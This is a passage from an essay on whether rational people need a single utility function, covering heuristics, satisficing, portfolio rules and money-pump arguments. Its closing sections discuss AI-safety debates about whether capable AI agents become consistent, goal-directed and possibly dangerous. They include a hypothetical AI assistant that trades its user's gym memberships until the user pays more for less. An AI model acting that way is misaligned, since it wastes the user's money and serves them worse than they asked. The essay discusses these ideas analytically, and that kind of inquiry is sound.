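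This would explain why context matters so much, and it fits Hayden and Niv's suggestion that people learn what to do without learning what it's worth. But it doesn't completely remove the common scale. If smiles and juice both strengthen whatever thoughts came before them, something has to determine how much each one strengthens those thoughts, and Sripada says learning requires that kind of currency.

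Shard theory seems most plausible for habits. A commenter on *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a forum essay that checks the theory against research on how brains learn values, thought the theory was right about very basic reinforcement learners but wondered whether larger systems develop higher-level goals. Ana might read a book about farming and give up ham that evening, before anyone has rewarded her for refusing it. Pope and Turner could say that earlier praise had strengthened her shard for acting on good arguments. But that would explain her choice only if we knew about the shard beforehand.

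Other critics dispute the claim that genes don't specify people's values in detail. Twin studies suggest that genes account for part of the differences in how people think and what they prefer. This doesn't refute the theory, since genes could affect what a person finds rewarding, but it means that two people with the same history of rewards might end up with different values.

A more serious problem is that nobody has defined shards mathematically or said how to count them. As with the models of many selves, if the theory's proponents can add a shard whenever they need one, the theory can fit any behaviour. *Broad picture of human values*, another forum essay, tries to reconcile the theory with a single utility function that stays the same across lifetimes and cultures while everything people say and do varies. That function would be at least as hard to test as the shards.

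Defenders of shard theory have said that the best way to refute it is to challenge its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain doesn't use reinforcement learning. More direct tests are difficult in people, because a person's shards would depend on thousands of past rewards that nobody recorded, but they should be easier in animals. The starlings preferred the symbol they had learned when hungry, even after being fed, much as the theory would predict, and the experimenters knew exactly what each bird had eaten and when.

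## Heuristic rationality

If Ana acts on learned habits, she can get through a day without working out what anything is worth to her. According to heuristic rationality, working it out often wouldn't improve her choices, though a defender of the single utility function may argue that it would. On this view, choosing well means using simple rules that work in one's environment and within one's limits, and a person who does this is rational whether or not she maximises anything. If this view is right, it supports premise 4, that someone with many objectives can still be rational.

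### Problems too big to solve

Suppose Ana wants to visit the 50 largest cities in the United States and get home by the shortest route. She has about 3 × 10⁶² routes to choose from, and Gigerenzer (2019) points out in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* that no computer could check them all in her lifetime. Clever methods can rule out most routes without checking each one, and three mathematicians found the shortest tour of 49 cities in 1954. But nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem of this kind, and Ana has to work out her route in her head.

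A common rule of thumb is to always go to the nearest place she hasn't visited yet. Say her errands are all on one long street, with a shop 1 km east of home, a library 1.5 km west and a friend's house 4 km east. If she follows the rule, she goes to the shop, the library, the friend's house and then home, which is 13 km. The shortest route is 11 km, so she walks 2 km further than necessary but doesn't have to plan the route.

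Even storing a full set of preferences can be impractical. Fifty yes-or-no facts combine into 2⁵⁰ possible situations, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and each needs its own utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses this example to explain why robot designers need simplifications. If the robot cares about only 20 of the facts, and each contributes separately to the total utility, 40 numbers are enough.

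The possibilities are known for routes and robots, but Ana often can't list everything that might happen. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to people who supply their own probabilities. He thought the theory suited only what he called small worlds, such as a lottery, where the agent knows every possible state of the world and the consequences of each action in each state. Savage wrote that "it is even utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" by considering every possibility in advance.

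Ana can turn the picnic into a small world by considering only the rain. If she puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent, and values a dry picnic at 10, a wet one at 0 and lunch in a café at 6, the picnic averages 7 and she should choose it. But the park sometimes closes for concerts. If it closes on a quarter of dry days, and sandwiches in the car park are worth 2, a dry day averages 8 and the picnic only 5.6, so she should go to the café. According to Gigerenzer, Savage knew that a more detailed small world could give a different answer. The theory has no rule for when Ana should stop adding other possibilities, such as wasps or train strikes.

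Gigerenzer concludes that the axioms have no authority outside small worlds. That may be too strong, since we could still expect Ana to be consistent about rain and concerts once she has decided to consider them. But deciding what to consider is most of the work of planning a picnic, and the axioms don't help with it.

### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people deal with such problems by looking for something good enough, which he later called satisficing.

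1. Set a minimum standard, or aspiration level, for each thing you care about.
2. Look at the options one at a time.
3. Take the first option that meets every standard.
4. If good options are hard to find, lower the standards. If they are easy to find, raise them.

Suppose Ana is looking for a flat from a list and starts with limits of £900 a month and a 30-minute commute. Whenever she has seen three flats without success, or reaches the end of the list, she raises her limits by £50 and five minutes. When she reaches the end, she also goes back to the start.

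| Flat | Rent | Commute | Her limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £950 | 20 min | £900, 30 min | Too expensive |
| B | £850 | 45 min | £900, 30 min | Too far |
| C | £1,000 | 25 min | £900, 30 min | Too expensive |
| D | £880 | 40 min | £950, 35 min | Too far |
| E | £940 | 35 min | £950, 35 min | She takes it |

Ana never decides how many pounds a minute is worth. Simon meant the procedure partly for people whose values can't be measured on a common scale, such as someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige. The economist Reinhard Selten later developed this idea into a fuller theory with a separate aspiration level for each goal.

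If Ana's limits never moved and she always saw the flats in the same order, a utility function could represent her choices. It would rank the acceptable flats first, in the order she sees them, then taking no flat, then all the others. But her limits do move. If A and E had been the only flats, she would have rejected both, relaxed her limits and gone back to A, which would then qualify. So she picks E from the five flats but A from the pair, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Most people would also say that A is the better flat, since it costs only £10 more and saves her half an hour a day.

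This kind of search can take much less work than finding the best option in a harder problem. Simon tried a similar search on two chess positions. A game can continue in about 10²⁴ ways over the next eight moves by each player, but Simon had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one.

The aspiration level still has to be chosen, and Simon worked out the best one for someone selling a house. Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, and each is equally likely to be £200,000, £240,000 or £280,000. On the last day she has to take whatever she is offered, which is £240,000 on average, so on the second day she should accept only £280,000. If she rejects the first offer, she can therefore expect ⅓ × £280,000 + ⅔ × £240,000, or about £253,000, which is the least she should accept on the first day. The best acceptance price falls from day to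 day, much as Ana's standards did.

To calculate it, however, the seller needs to know the chance of every offer on every later day. Simon suggested that someone who doesn't know this can start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. He thought people were capable of this kind of rationality in many practical situations, but usually not of the kind that requires the full calculation.

### One good reason

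Gigerenzer took up Simon's approach and asked where simple rules succeed. He calls a rule ecologically rational to the extent that it suits the environment where a person uses it. His main example is take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which city has more people.

The rule relies on cues, such as whether a city has a top football team. A cue's validity is how often it has pointed to the right answer when it pointed to either:

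v = C / (C + W),

where C is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. If exactly one city had a top team in 30 earlier comparisons, and that city was the larger one in 27, the validity is 27/30 = 0.9. Ana goes through the cues from the most valid to the least, stops at the first one that separates the two cities, and picks the city it favours. Here are two invented cities.

| Cue | Validity | Arden | Brill |
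|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capital | 0.95 | No | No |
| Top football team | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| University | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| Fast trains | 0.75 | No | Yes |

Neither city is a capital, so Ana moves on to football and guesses that Arden is larger. She never looks at the last two cues, which both favour Brill. If the cues were independent evidence, this would be a mistake. Football gives odds of 9 to 1 for Arden, while the university and the trains give odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 1 for Brill, which multiply to 12 to 1. But universities and fast trains tend to go together, so the second cue adds less than its odds suggest, and Ana's validities are only estimates.

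Gigerenzer lists conditions under which take-the-best gives the same answer as adding up all the cues with weights. One is that each weight is larger than all the later weights combined, as with 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, so later cues can't outweigh an earlier one. With these weights, Arden scores ½ and Brill ⅜. Another is that one city does at least as well as the other on every cue, and better on at least one. Özgür Şimşek checked 51 real datasets in 2013 and found that in half of them, at least one of the conditions held in 90 per cent or more of the comparisons.

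A utility function can represent choices of this kind when the cues are yes-or-no, since the weights 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ define one. Gigerenzer's claim that no utility function can do so is true for attributes like rent and distance if both vary continuously and the smallest difference in rent outweighs any difference in distance.

But if the rule changes slightly, no utility function can describe it. Suppose Ana compares flats by rent, but ignores differences of less than £50 and picks the shorter commute instead. She sees one flat at £900 with a 40-minute commute, another at £940 with 30 minutes, and a third at £980 with 20 minutes. She prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because the rents are close and the commutes are shorter. But she prefers the first to the third, because it saves her £80. Her preferences form a cycle, although each comparison was sensible.

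### Why ignoring data can help

Many people assume that a simple rule saves effort at the cost of accuracy. Gigerenzer argues that it can also be more accurate, and explains this with a standard result from statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average. Variance is how much they would change if the method learned from a different sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

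Suppose Ana wants to estimate the average time it takes to get to her brother's new house. Trips of that distance across the city average 30 minutes. The true average for this one is 33, and single trips vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If she makes one trip and uses its time as her estimate, the estimate has no bias but a variance of 100. If she ignores the trip and guesses 30, her variance is zero and her bias is 3 minutes, which gives a squared error of 9. So on average she does much better by ignoring the trip. With more trips the variance of their average falls, and from the twelfth trip on, their average is a better estimate than 30.

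Ana could reduce the error slightly further, to about 8.3, by giving her one trip a weight of 8 per cent and the city average the rest. Bayesian statisticians include starting guesses in their methods for this reason, so they can accept that one trip deserves little weight. But Ana could calculate the 8 per cent only if she already knew how atypical her brother's house was.

Take-the-best likewise ignores some cues, which adds some bias but reduces variance because there are fewer things to estimate. Gigerenzer reports that in tests since the 1990s it has predicted as well as or better than multiple regression and several machine-learning methods, except when the samples were very large. An even simpler rule, which shop managers often use, is to assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months won't come back. In a 2008 study, this rule predicted purchases better than a complex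 statistical model that used more of the customer's history.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a comparison of simple rules that add up cues with crude weights. For almost every dataset, at least one of these rules predicted well, but no single rule did well on every dataset. If we choose the rule after seeing the results, we will nearly always find a heuristic that seems to work. A defender of ecological rationality therefore has to say beforehand which rule suits which environment, as Gigerenzer tries to do with his conditions for take-the-best.

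### Splitting the money equally

The best-known case of a simple rule beating a sophisticated one comes from investment. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets for the best balance of average return and risk. To use his method on 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. The simple rule is to put an equal amount into each asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this rule with 14 models, made up of Markowitz's method and its extensions, on seven datasets and found that none was consistently better.

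An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), shows why. It uses the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the return. These are monthly figures for three of the datasets.

| Data | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz with past data | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
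| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| Shares grouped by size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

Splitting money equally among assets works better than choosing a portfolio from averages and correlations estimated from past returns, though an investor who knew the true values could do far better than the equal split.

Small errors in estimated returns do a lot of damage. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets that both return 8 per cent on average, with a volatility of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. Suppose the investor wrongly estimates the first return at 9 per cent. Each asset's share is proportional to its own estimated return minus 0.99 times the other's, which gives 9 − 7.92 = 1.08 for the first and 8 − 8.91 = −0.91 for the second. Scaled to add up to 100 per cent, the shares are 635 and −535. The investor therefore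 borrows and sells more than five times their wealth of the second asset to buy the first. The portfolio's true average return is still 8 per cent, but its volatility rises to about 26 per cent.

DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how much past data Markowitz's basic method would need to be expected to beat the equal split. With figures typical of US shares, it needs more than 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50, while investors normally use 60 or 120 months.

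The figure of 6,000 months, or 500 years, has become part of a popular story about the power of heuristics. Collins argues in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research behind the story is messier. The figure applies to the basic optimising method with 50 assets. With only three assets, several of the optimising models earned more than the equal split after adjustment for risk, though the differences could have been due to chance. One model that ignores estimated returns, uses only variances and correlations, and excludes short selling had a higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split in four of the six datasets in the draft's table, although only one difference was statistically significant. This suggests that investors may do best to ignore some of the data and use the rest.

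The choice of datasets also matters. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investors' website, reports that DeMiguel and colleagues tested portfolios of shares rather than individual shares, and acknowledged that this gives the equal split an advantage. Portfolios are already diversified, so investors lose less by dividing money equally among them. Li warns that a rule can look good because of the few datasets a researcher happened to use, and tests the equal split against 13 rival rules on many more. Gelmini (2024), who replicated the study by DeMiguel and colleagues, says its conclusion applies to standard versions of Markowitz's method in well-defined settings. DeMiguel and colleagues said they were using the equal split as a benchmark, not recommending it. Their study is good evidence that an optimal method can lose when people have to estimate its inputs, but weaker evidence that anyone should split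 their savings equally.

### The cost of thinking

If some procedures suit a situation better than others, we might try to work out which one is best. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths do this in what they call resource-rational analysis. They score each procedure that a person's mind could carry out:

value of a procedure = expected utility of the resulting choice − expected cost of the thinking.

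Suppose Ana could take the first flat she sees, satisfice by taking the first one that is good enough, or compare every flat in the city. The resource-rational procedure is the one with the highest value.

| Procedure | Expected utility | Cost of thinking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first flat | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Satisfice | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Compare every flat | 9 | 4 | 5 |

She should satisfice. But if she were buying the flat and ten times as much were at stake, the values would be 50, 79 and 86, and she should compare every flat. The theory therefore predicts that people will think harder when more is at stake, which we can test.

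Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, thinks the resource-rational approach provides the best case for heuristics. In one model of this kind, by the economist Xavier Gabaix, a person picks out the few considerations that matter most and solves the problem using only those. Karlan reports that this model predicts people's reasoning better than models in which they calculate expected utilities in full, and that resource-rational methods have also done well in studies of perception, betting and planning.

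An obvious worry is a regress, because Ana would have to think to find out which procedure is best, and that thinking takes effort too. Savage raised a similar problem in 1967. According to the theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of π should calculate the digit, even if this costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to include the effort of thinking in the theory would lead to a paradox, but couldn't prove it. Lieder and Griffiths avoid the regress because the researcher does the calculation, while Ana may have picked up her procedure by trial and error. Their analysis therefore explains why her procedure is good, but not how she could find it.

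### The utility function as judge

These arguments all defend simple rules by their results, so a defender of the single utility function can accept them all. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that the theory requires people to choose the acts with the highest expected utility, but not to calculate it. A musician who tried to work out the expected utility of each note would play badly. Habits and heuristics may be efficient ways of maximising expected utility, in which case the theory predicts that people should use them.

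The equal-split study gives this objection some support, because one of its measures, the average return minus half the variance, is roughly the expected utility of an investor with a particular degree of risk aversion. When the equal split scored well on that measure, it was therefore a good way of maximising a utility function.

So Ana can use heuristics to choose a flat without consulting a utility function. If she relaxes her standards as she searches, or ignores small differences in rent, her choices may also be impossible to represent with any utility function. But a utility function may still be the standard for judging how good her heuristics are.

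But this defence has a gap. Suppose turning left is worth 5 to Ana and turning right is worth 7, and working out which is better would lower her utility by 1. Working it out and then turning right is worth 6, which is less than the 7 she gets by just turning right. So if we judge acts by their expected utility, thinking is never the best thing to do. This happens because the theory describes someone who already knows everything that follows from what she knows. If you offer Ana £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, the best act is to say "181 and 457", and by this standard she is irrational if she doesn't.

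A standard like that can't help her choose among procedures she can carry out. Resource-rational analysis can help, but it still needs a utility function, which it uses to rank procedures instead of acts.

The economist Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, wants a model to include the procedure people use to decide. He calls a model "a bad model" if the people in it break the rules of rationality and it doesn't specify the reasoning that leads them to. One of his examples is an election with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate. Each voter asks two other people how they will vote. If both name the same candidate, the voter assumes the result is already decided and votes for his favourite. If they name different candidates, he votes for whichever of the two he prefers. So a left-wing voter who hears "centre" and "right" votes for the centre.

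Suppose the left and the right each have 40 per cent of the voters and the centre has 20. Voting intentions settle when about 24 per cent of the voters on each side have switched to the centre. The centrist then gets 39 per cent of the vote and the others about 30 per cent each, so the candidate who started with the fewest supporters wins. We can see exactly which steps lead to this result, though Rubinstein doesn't offer such models as forecasts. By his standard, Ana's search for a flat is a model, but the statement that her aims depend on context isn't yet one. Meeting his demand doesn't remove the utility function either, since each voter keeps an ordinary ranking of the candidates and the procedure replaces only the calculation.

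### Judging by accuracy

A decision procedure still needs a standard to be judged by, and some philosophers think that standard can be something other than utility. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that we should judge how people think as well as what they end up believing, and that we should judge their thinking by what their minds can do. We shouldn't call Ana irrational for failing to do sums that are beyond her, just as we wouldn't call her irrational for failing to lift a five-ton boulder. Nor should we require thinking that she could do but only with too much time or effort.

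The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that there is no principled way to decide which limits excuse a person. A small working memory and wishful thinking are both limits, but only the first seems to be an excuse. Thorstad answers that the limits that excuse a person are fixed features of her mind, such as the capacity of her memory. Wishful thinking doesn't excuse her because she could have reasoned differently with the same mind. Thorstad doesn't claim that this distinction is perfectly sharp.

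If Ana reasons as well as her mind allows, she will sometimes end up with inconsistent beliefs. Thorstad thinks we may call those beliefs either rational or irrational but produced by rational thinking. Either way, she could have avoided them only by reasoning wastefully.

Thorstad's account is compatible with several standards for judging procedures, including accuracy, coherence and the promotion of value. If we judge procedures by the value they promote, and measure that value with one number, we are again using the utility function to judge them. Judging them by accuracy doesn't use a utility function, or at least not the one that describes what Ana wants.

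Karlan chooses accuracy. He argues that because ideal reasoning isn't available to people, they can only choose between heuristics and clumsy attempts at ideal reasoning, and the heuristics often give more accurate answers. He calls using heuristics in such cases a local maximum, meaning that it is better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall. An adviser who knew everything about Ana, including her limits, would tell her to use the heuristic.

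Karlan doesn't defend every heuristic. If you have heard of Munich but not of Dortmund, it is sensible to guess that Munich is larger, but he regards this as a way to guess and not as a way to form beliefs. Early results suggested that people could beat professional investors by buying shares in companies they recognised, but at least two later studies failed to find this. He also accepts that heuristics become much less accurate outside the kinds of situation people normally meet, whereas valid logic works everywhere.

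For some questions, such as which city is larger, we can judge rules by how often they are right, without a utility function or any knowledge of what people want. But there is no fact about which flat Ana should want, so we can't judge her satisficing this way. Karlan's defence concerns reasoning about what is true, but most of the dispute over utility functions is about what to choose.

### Several standards at once

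Gigerenzer would judge a heuristic by several goals, including how accurate it is, how fast it is and how few cues it needs. This avoids a single score only if we don't have to combine the goals. Suppose one rule is right 80 per cent of the time and uses two cues, a second is right 83 per cent of the time and uses nine, and a third is right 78 per cent of the time and uses four. We can reject the third, because the first is more accurate and uses fewer cues. To choose between the first two, we have to decide whether three percentage points of accuracy are worth seven more cues. If we settle on a rate of exchange between accuracy and cues, we have a utility function for rules.

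Gigerenzer also notes that a doctor's rule can miss sick patients or raise false alarms, and that researchers can design a heuristic with whatever balance of the two errors they want. But preferring a particular balance means setting a rate of exchange between the errors, as a doctor does who would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed heart attack.

We could instead satisfice by using the quickest rule that is right at least 75 per cent of the time, or accept that neither rule is better. In both cases the goals stay separate, and Gigerenzer's reply does remove the utility function. But then we can no longer say which heuristic is best, only that some are acceptable and that some are worse than others in every respect.

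### Coherence within one decision

In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim argues that a person's preferences need to be coherent only within one decision problem. He still uses utility functions, but not a single one for all of a person's decisions. He argues that coherence across all decision problems would require preferences over complete descriptions of the world, down to the position of every particle, and no human being can entertain such a description. Kim compares this to asking people to rank dog whistles consistently by how startling they sound, where the demand for consistency doesn't apply because people can't hear the whistles.

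On Kim's account, a person starts a decision by adopting a goal, which determines how much each of her values matters, if at all. Suppose Ana is running a marathon without enough training and decides to finish unless doing so would permanently injure her. The only values that now matter are success and health. Given her goal, she ranks finishing in temporary pain above stopping in good health, and stopping in good health above finishing with a permanent injury. If she had decided to finish whatever happened, she would rank finishing with a permanent injury above stopping. Each goal gives her a coherent ranking for that race, but she needn't use the same ranking for the next race or for choosing between jobs.

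This looks too permissive, because someone whose only goal is money would be indifferent between two bets with the same average winnings, even if one also guaranteed a flogging. Kim replies that this person chooses coherently between the bets but has chosen his goal badly, since a goal that included avoiding pain couldn't have left him worse off. Choosing a goal is itself a decision, and we can judge it in the same way. We can also judge a person's whole strategy for choosing goals. Kim calls people "flip-floppers" if they reverse their preferences when an experimenter asks the question differently, and thinks they lack a coherent strategy even though they may be coherent each time.

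Local coherence therefore replaces the single function with many small ones, and it fits what we know about context better than the standard theory does. But every time we ask whether Ana chose the right goal, we need a wider ranking to judge it by. If rationality required her to keep asking, the widest ranking would cover all her decisions, and it would be the single function again. Kim doubts that rationality requires her to keep asking. He adds that a goal such as being a good son can justify itself at every level, so a person who has it can stop there. That may work for someone with one overriding goal. Ana wants to be a good daughter, a good friend and good at her job, and when these goals conflict she can't settle the conflict by appealing to one of them.

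## Whether inconsistent choosers must lose

If Ana has no single ranking to settle conflicts between her goals, a defender of the single utility function can warn her that other people will be able to take her money. This is the money-pump argument against premise 4:

1. If a person's preferences break any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, someone could offer her a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off by her own ranking.
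2. A rational person wouldn't accept such a series.
3. So a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and she chooses as if she maximised expected utility.

The argument is most convincing when a person's preferences form a cycle.

### A penny a swap

Ana's rule of ignoring rent differences under £50 gave her such a cycle. She prefers the £940 flat to the £900 one, the £980 flat to the £940 one, and the £900 flat to the £980 one.

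Suppose she has reserved the £900 flat, and a landlord who owns all three flats charges a penny to change a reservation. She pays a penny for the £940 flat, another for the £980 flat, and a third to go back to the £900 flat. She now has the flat she started with and is 3p poorer. After a hundred rounds she would be £3 poorer.

This pump works only if the swaps themselves don't matter to Ana. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris, so the airline hasn't pumped any money out of them. Ana's 3p would also be well spent if she enjoyed changing her reservation, but she doesn't, so she has wasted it.

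Premise 2 is also open to question. If the £50 rule saves Ana hours of comparing flats, it may be worth losing a few pennies now and then. She would have to give up the rule only if the landlord kept taking pennies from her and she didn't notice.

### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

The landlord's pump also works only if Ana considers each offer by itself. Suppose she knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the series. She can see that if she takes the £980 flat, she will then swap it for the £900 one. Taking the £980 flat therefore means ending up with the £900 flat, and she likes the £940 flat better than that. So she pays one penny for the £940 flat and stops. The pump fails because she prefers this outcome to what she started with.

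A different schedule catches her even if she looks ahead. This time each offer comes only if she has refused the earlier ones.

| Day | Offer | What Ana would do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Pay a penny to keep the £900 flat and hear no more offers | Pay |
| Tuesday | Swap the £900 flat for the £980 flat | Swap |
| Wednesday | Swap the £900 flat for the £940 flat | Swap |

We have to read the table from the bottom. On Wednesday she would take the £940 flat. On Tuesday she would therefore be choosing between the £980 and £940 flats, and would take the £980 one. On Monday she is choosing between the £980 and £900 flats, so she pays a penny to keep the £900 one. She would have kept it without paying if she had refused all three offers.

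She could avoid this by deciding on Sunday to refuse everything and then sticking to her decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It requires her to turn down the £940 flat on Wednesday, although by then she prefers it to the one she has.

Keeping to a plan also protects people who violate independence, as in Allais's gambles, from a money pump. Suppose Ana holds a ticket with a 34 per cent chance of winning $2,400. She would prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, so she pays a cent to change the prize to a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. If the ticket wins, she can keep this gamble or change back to a certain $2,400. Like many people, she finds certainty attractive, so she pays another cent to change back. Whether or not the ticket wins, she would have been better off refusing both trades. If she had planned to keep the gamble and done so, she would have had the 33 per cent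 chance of $2,500 that she wanted at the start.

The same method protects someone whose plans reverse as a date gets nearer. On 22 May, Ana would pay a penny to exchange 10 due on 1 June for 15 due on 3 June. On 1 June, she would pay another penny to change back, unless she had bound herself to wait.

But if Ana's aims change, sticking to a plan can leave her worse off than the money pump would. Suppose she has a voucher for a vegetarian restaurant and pays a penny to swap it for one at a steakhouse. A month later she becomes a vegetarian and pays a penny to swap back. She now has her original voucher and 2p less, so she is worse off by both her old ranking and her new one than if she had never traded. A resolute Ana would have kept the steakhouse voucher, which would have saved her a penny but left her with a dinner she couldn't eat. So people can lose money because their aims change, but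 that doesn't mean they should stop their aims from changing or refuse to act on the new ones.

### A pump for people who can't decide

The money pump argument is weaker against incomplete preferences. Ana prefers law with a raise to law without one, but doesn't rank either against teaching. Suppose she has an offer of the law job with the raise. She may swap it for teaching, since she ranks neither above the other, and may then swap teaching for law without the raise for the same reason. She would end up with a worse offer than she started with, by her own ranking.

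Ana's preferences here only permit her to accept every swap, whereas in the cyclic case they required it if she took each swap by itself. If she decided each swap by tossing a coin, she would end up with the worse job a quarter of the time.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley used this difference in a 2023 forum essay, *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley was answering a version of the argument common in AI safety, that certain theorems prove an agent will pursue "dominated" strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems people usually cite proves the claim.

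Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's version both show which preferences a utility function can represent, but neither includes a claim about losses.

Dutch book theorems are about losses that result from inconsistent beliefs. If Ana thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain, she will pay 60p for each of two tickets, one paying £1 if it rains and the other paying £1 if it doesn't. She spends £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. This shows that something is wrong with her probabilities, but it doesn't restrict what she can want.

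The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that inconsistent choosers must lose. It states that a policy for responding to observations avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thornley points out that the pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so the argument relies heavily on the pump for completeness, the one with the jobs. Ana can escape that pump by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up law with a raise, she won't accept law without one, so she keeps the teaching job.

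Thornley also argues that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she turns down A to choose between B and C. She would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If the rule excludes B because it is worse than A, she must take C. C can't be worse than B, because then both would be worse than A and she wouldn't have turned A down.

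The assumption of fixed preferences matters here too. By the time Ana becomes a vegetarian, she has already turned down a free vegetarian voucher. She can now keep the steakhouse voucher or end up with a vegetarian voucher that has cost her 2p, and her new ranking puts both below the free one. The rule therefore forbids both. If it used her old ranking instead, it would leave her with the steakhouse voucher.

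### What the commenters said

Gustafsson replied under the essay that the rule is a form of resolute choice, which the book rejects. When Ana chooses between teaching and law, the job with the raise is gone. Nothing still available is better than law, so it is unclear why an offer she can no longer have should count against it. Gustafsson added that she could also avoid the pump by having complete preferences, so the pump alone gives her no reason to adopt Thornley's rule instead.

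Thornley answered that this would be a good objection to a claim about what rationality requires, but the essay was about what advanced AI systems will do. Such systems might well follow the rule, and they would be better than people at remembering what they had turned down.

Gustafsson's objection matters more for our question about people, because premise 4 is about rationality, but it isn't decisive. Most of us think that what we gave up earlier can be relevant to what we should accept now, and Ana can follow the rule without doing anything she disprefers. It seems harsh to call her irrational for using her memory to avoid a loss.

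Another commenter asked whether the rule makes her preferences complete after all. She gave up law with a raise in order to teach, so she now acts as if she preferred teaching to law. Thornley agreed that her preferences could become complete once she had turned down a wide enough range of options, but thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

Several people disliked the title. One compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions might be false, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Others thought complete preferences were unrealistic. Filling every gap in one's preferences takes a lot of thought, and doing it carelessly may create a cycle, which is easier to exploit than a gap.

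So money pumps give Ana a good reason to avoid cycles in her preferences, at least where someone might exploit those cycles. They give her much less reason to fill gaps in her preferences, and no single utility function can represent preferences with gaps.

### Pressure towards consistency

A commenter also asked who would bother to run a money pump. Few people meet a landlord like Ana's, but inconsistency may be wasteful even if nobody sets out to exploit it, and that waste may lead to change.

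Grace defends a claim of this kind. She accepts the point in Rohin Shah's 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, that some utility function fits any behaviour, including a robot's twitching. But she thinks this shows only that consistency rules out no behaviour, and that the interesting question is which behaviour it makes more likely. She describes three ways inconsistency could lead to change: an agent may notice that it is wasting resources and revise its preferences, whoever designs or selects the agent may prefer a less wasteful one, or the agent may lose out to more consistent competitors.

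One of her examples is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. If the assistant wants the user to have money and a good membership, but weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change. An observer could still say that it wanted exactly this sequence, but it has that reason however well some other utility function fits its behaviour.

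This depends on whether the agent has something inside it that we can call its preferences. To make that plausible, Grace imagines two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other disagree about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we'd expect only the second couple to reach agreement and drive off. One critic replied that we don't yet know enough about minds to identify preferences this way, and that Grace ends up defining them partly by behaviour, which brings back Shah's objection. The neuroscience of value hasn't settled that question for people either.

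Losing pennies also gives Ana no reason to change one preference rather than another, since dropping any one of the three would break her cycle of flats. Grace isn't sure that an inconsistent creature should always want to reform by its own standards, and she doesn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is. It evidently hasn't made human beings consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, and she gives their stubbornness about Allais's gambles as an example.

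### Do only outcomes matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long defended this kind of argument, objected in a comment on Shah's post that it missed how the argument works. If you would pay a penny each time to swap a banana for an apple, the apple for a cherry and the cherry for a banana, someone can take three pennies from you and leave you with the fruit you started with. In practice, he argued, when AI developers grade a system on later outcomes, training penalises strategies that end up back where they started. Natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as though they had ranked their desires.

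Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent. The second is that, if so, a very capable agent will behave consistently and possibly dangerously. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough without the first. Byrnes agreed that training on outcomes could make the first part true, but said people should argue for it openly.

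This exchange took place at least about six years after the post. In it, Byrnes mentions "RLVR" (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a system's answers), a name AI researchers began using only in late 2024.

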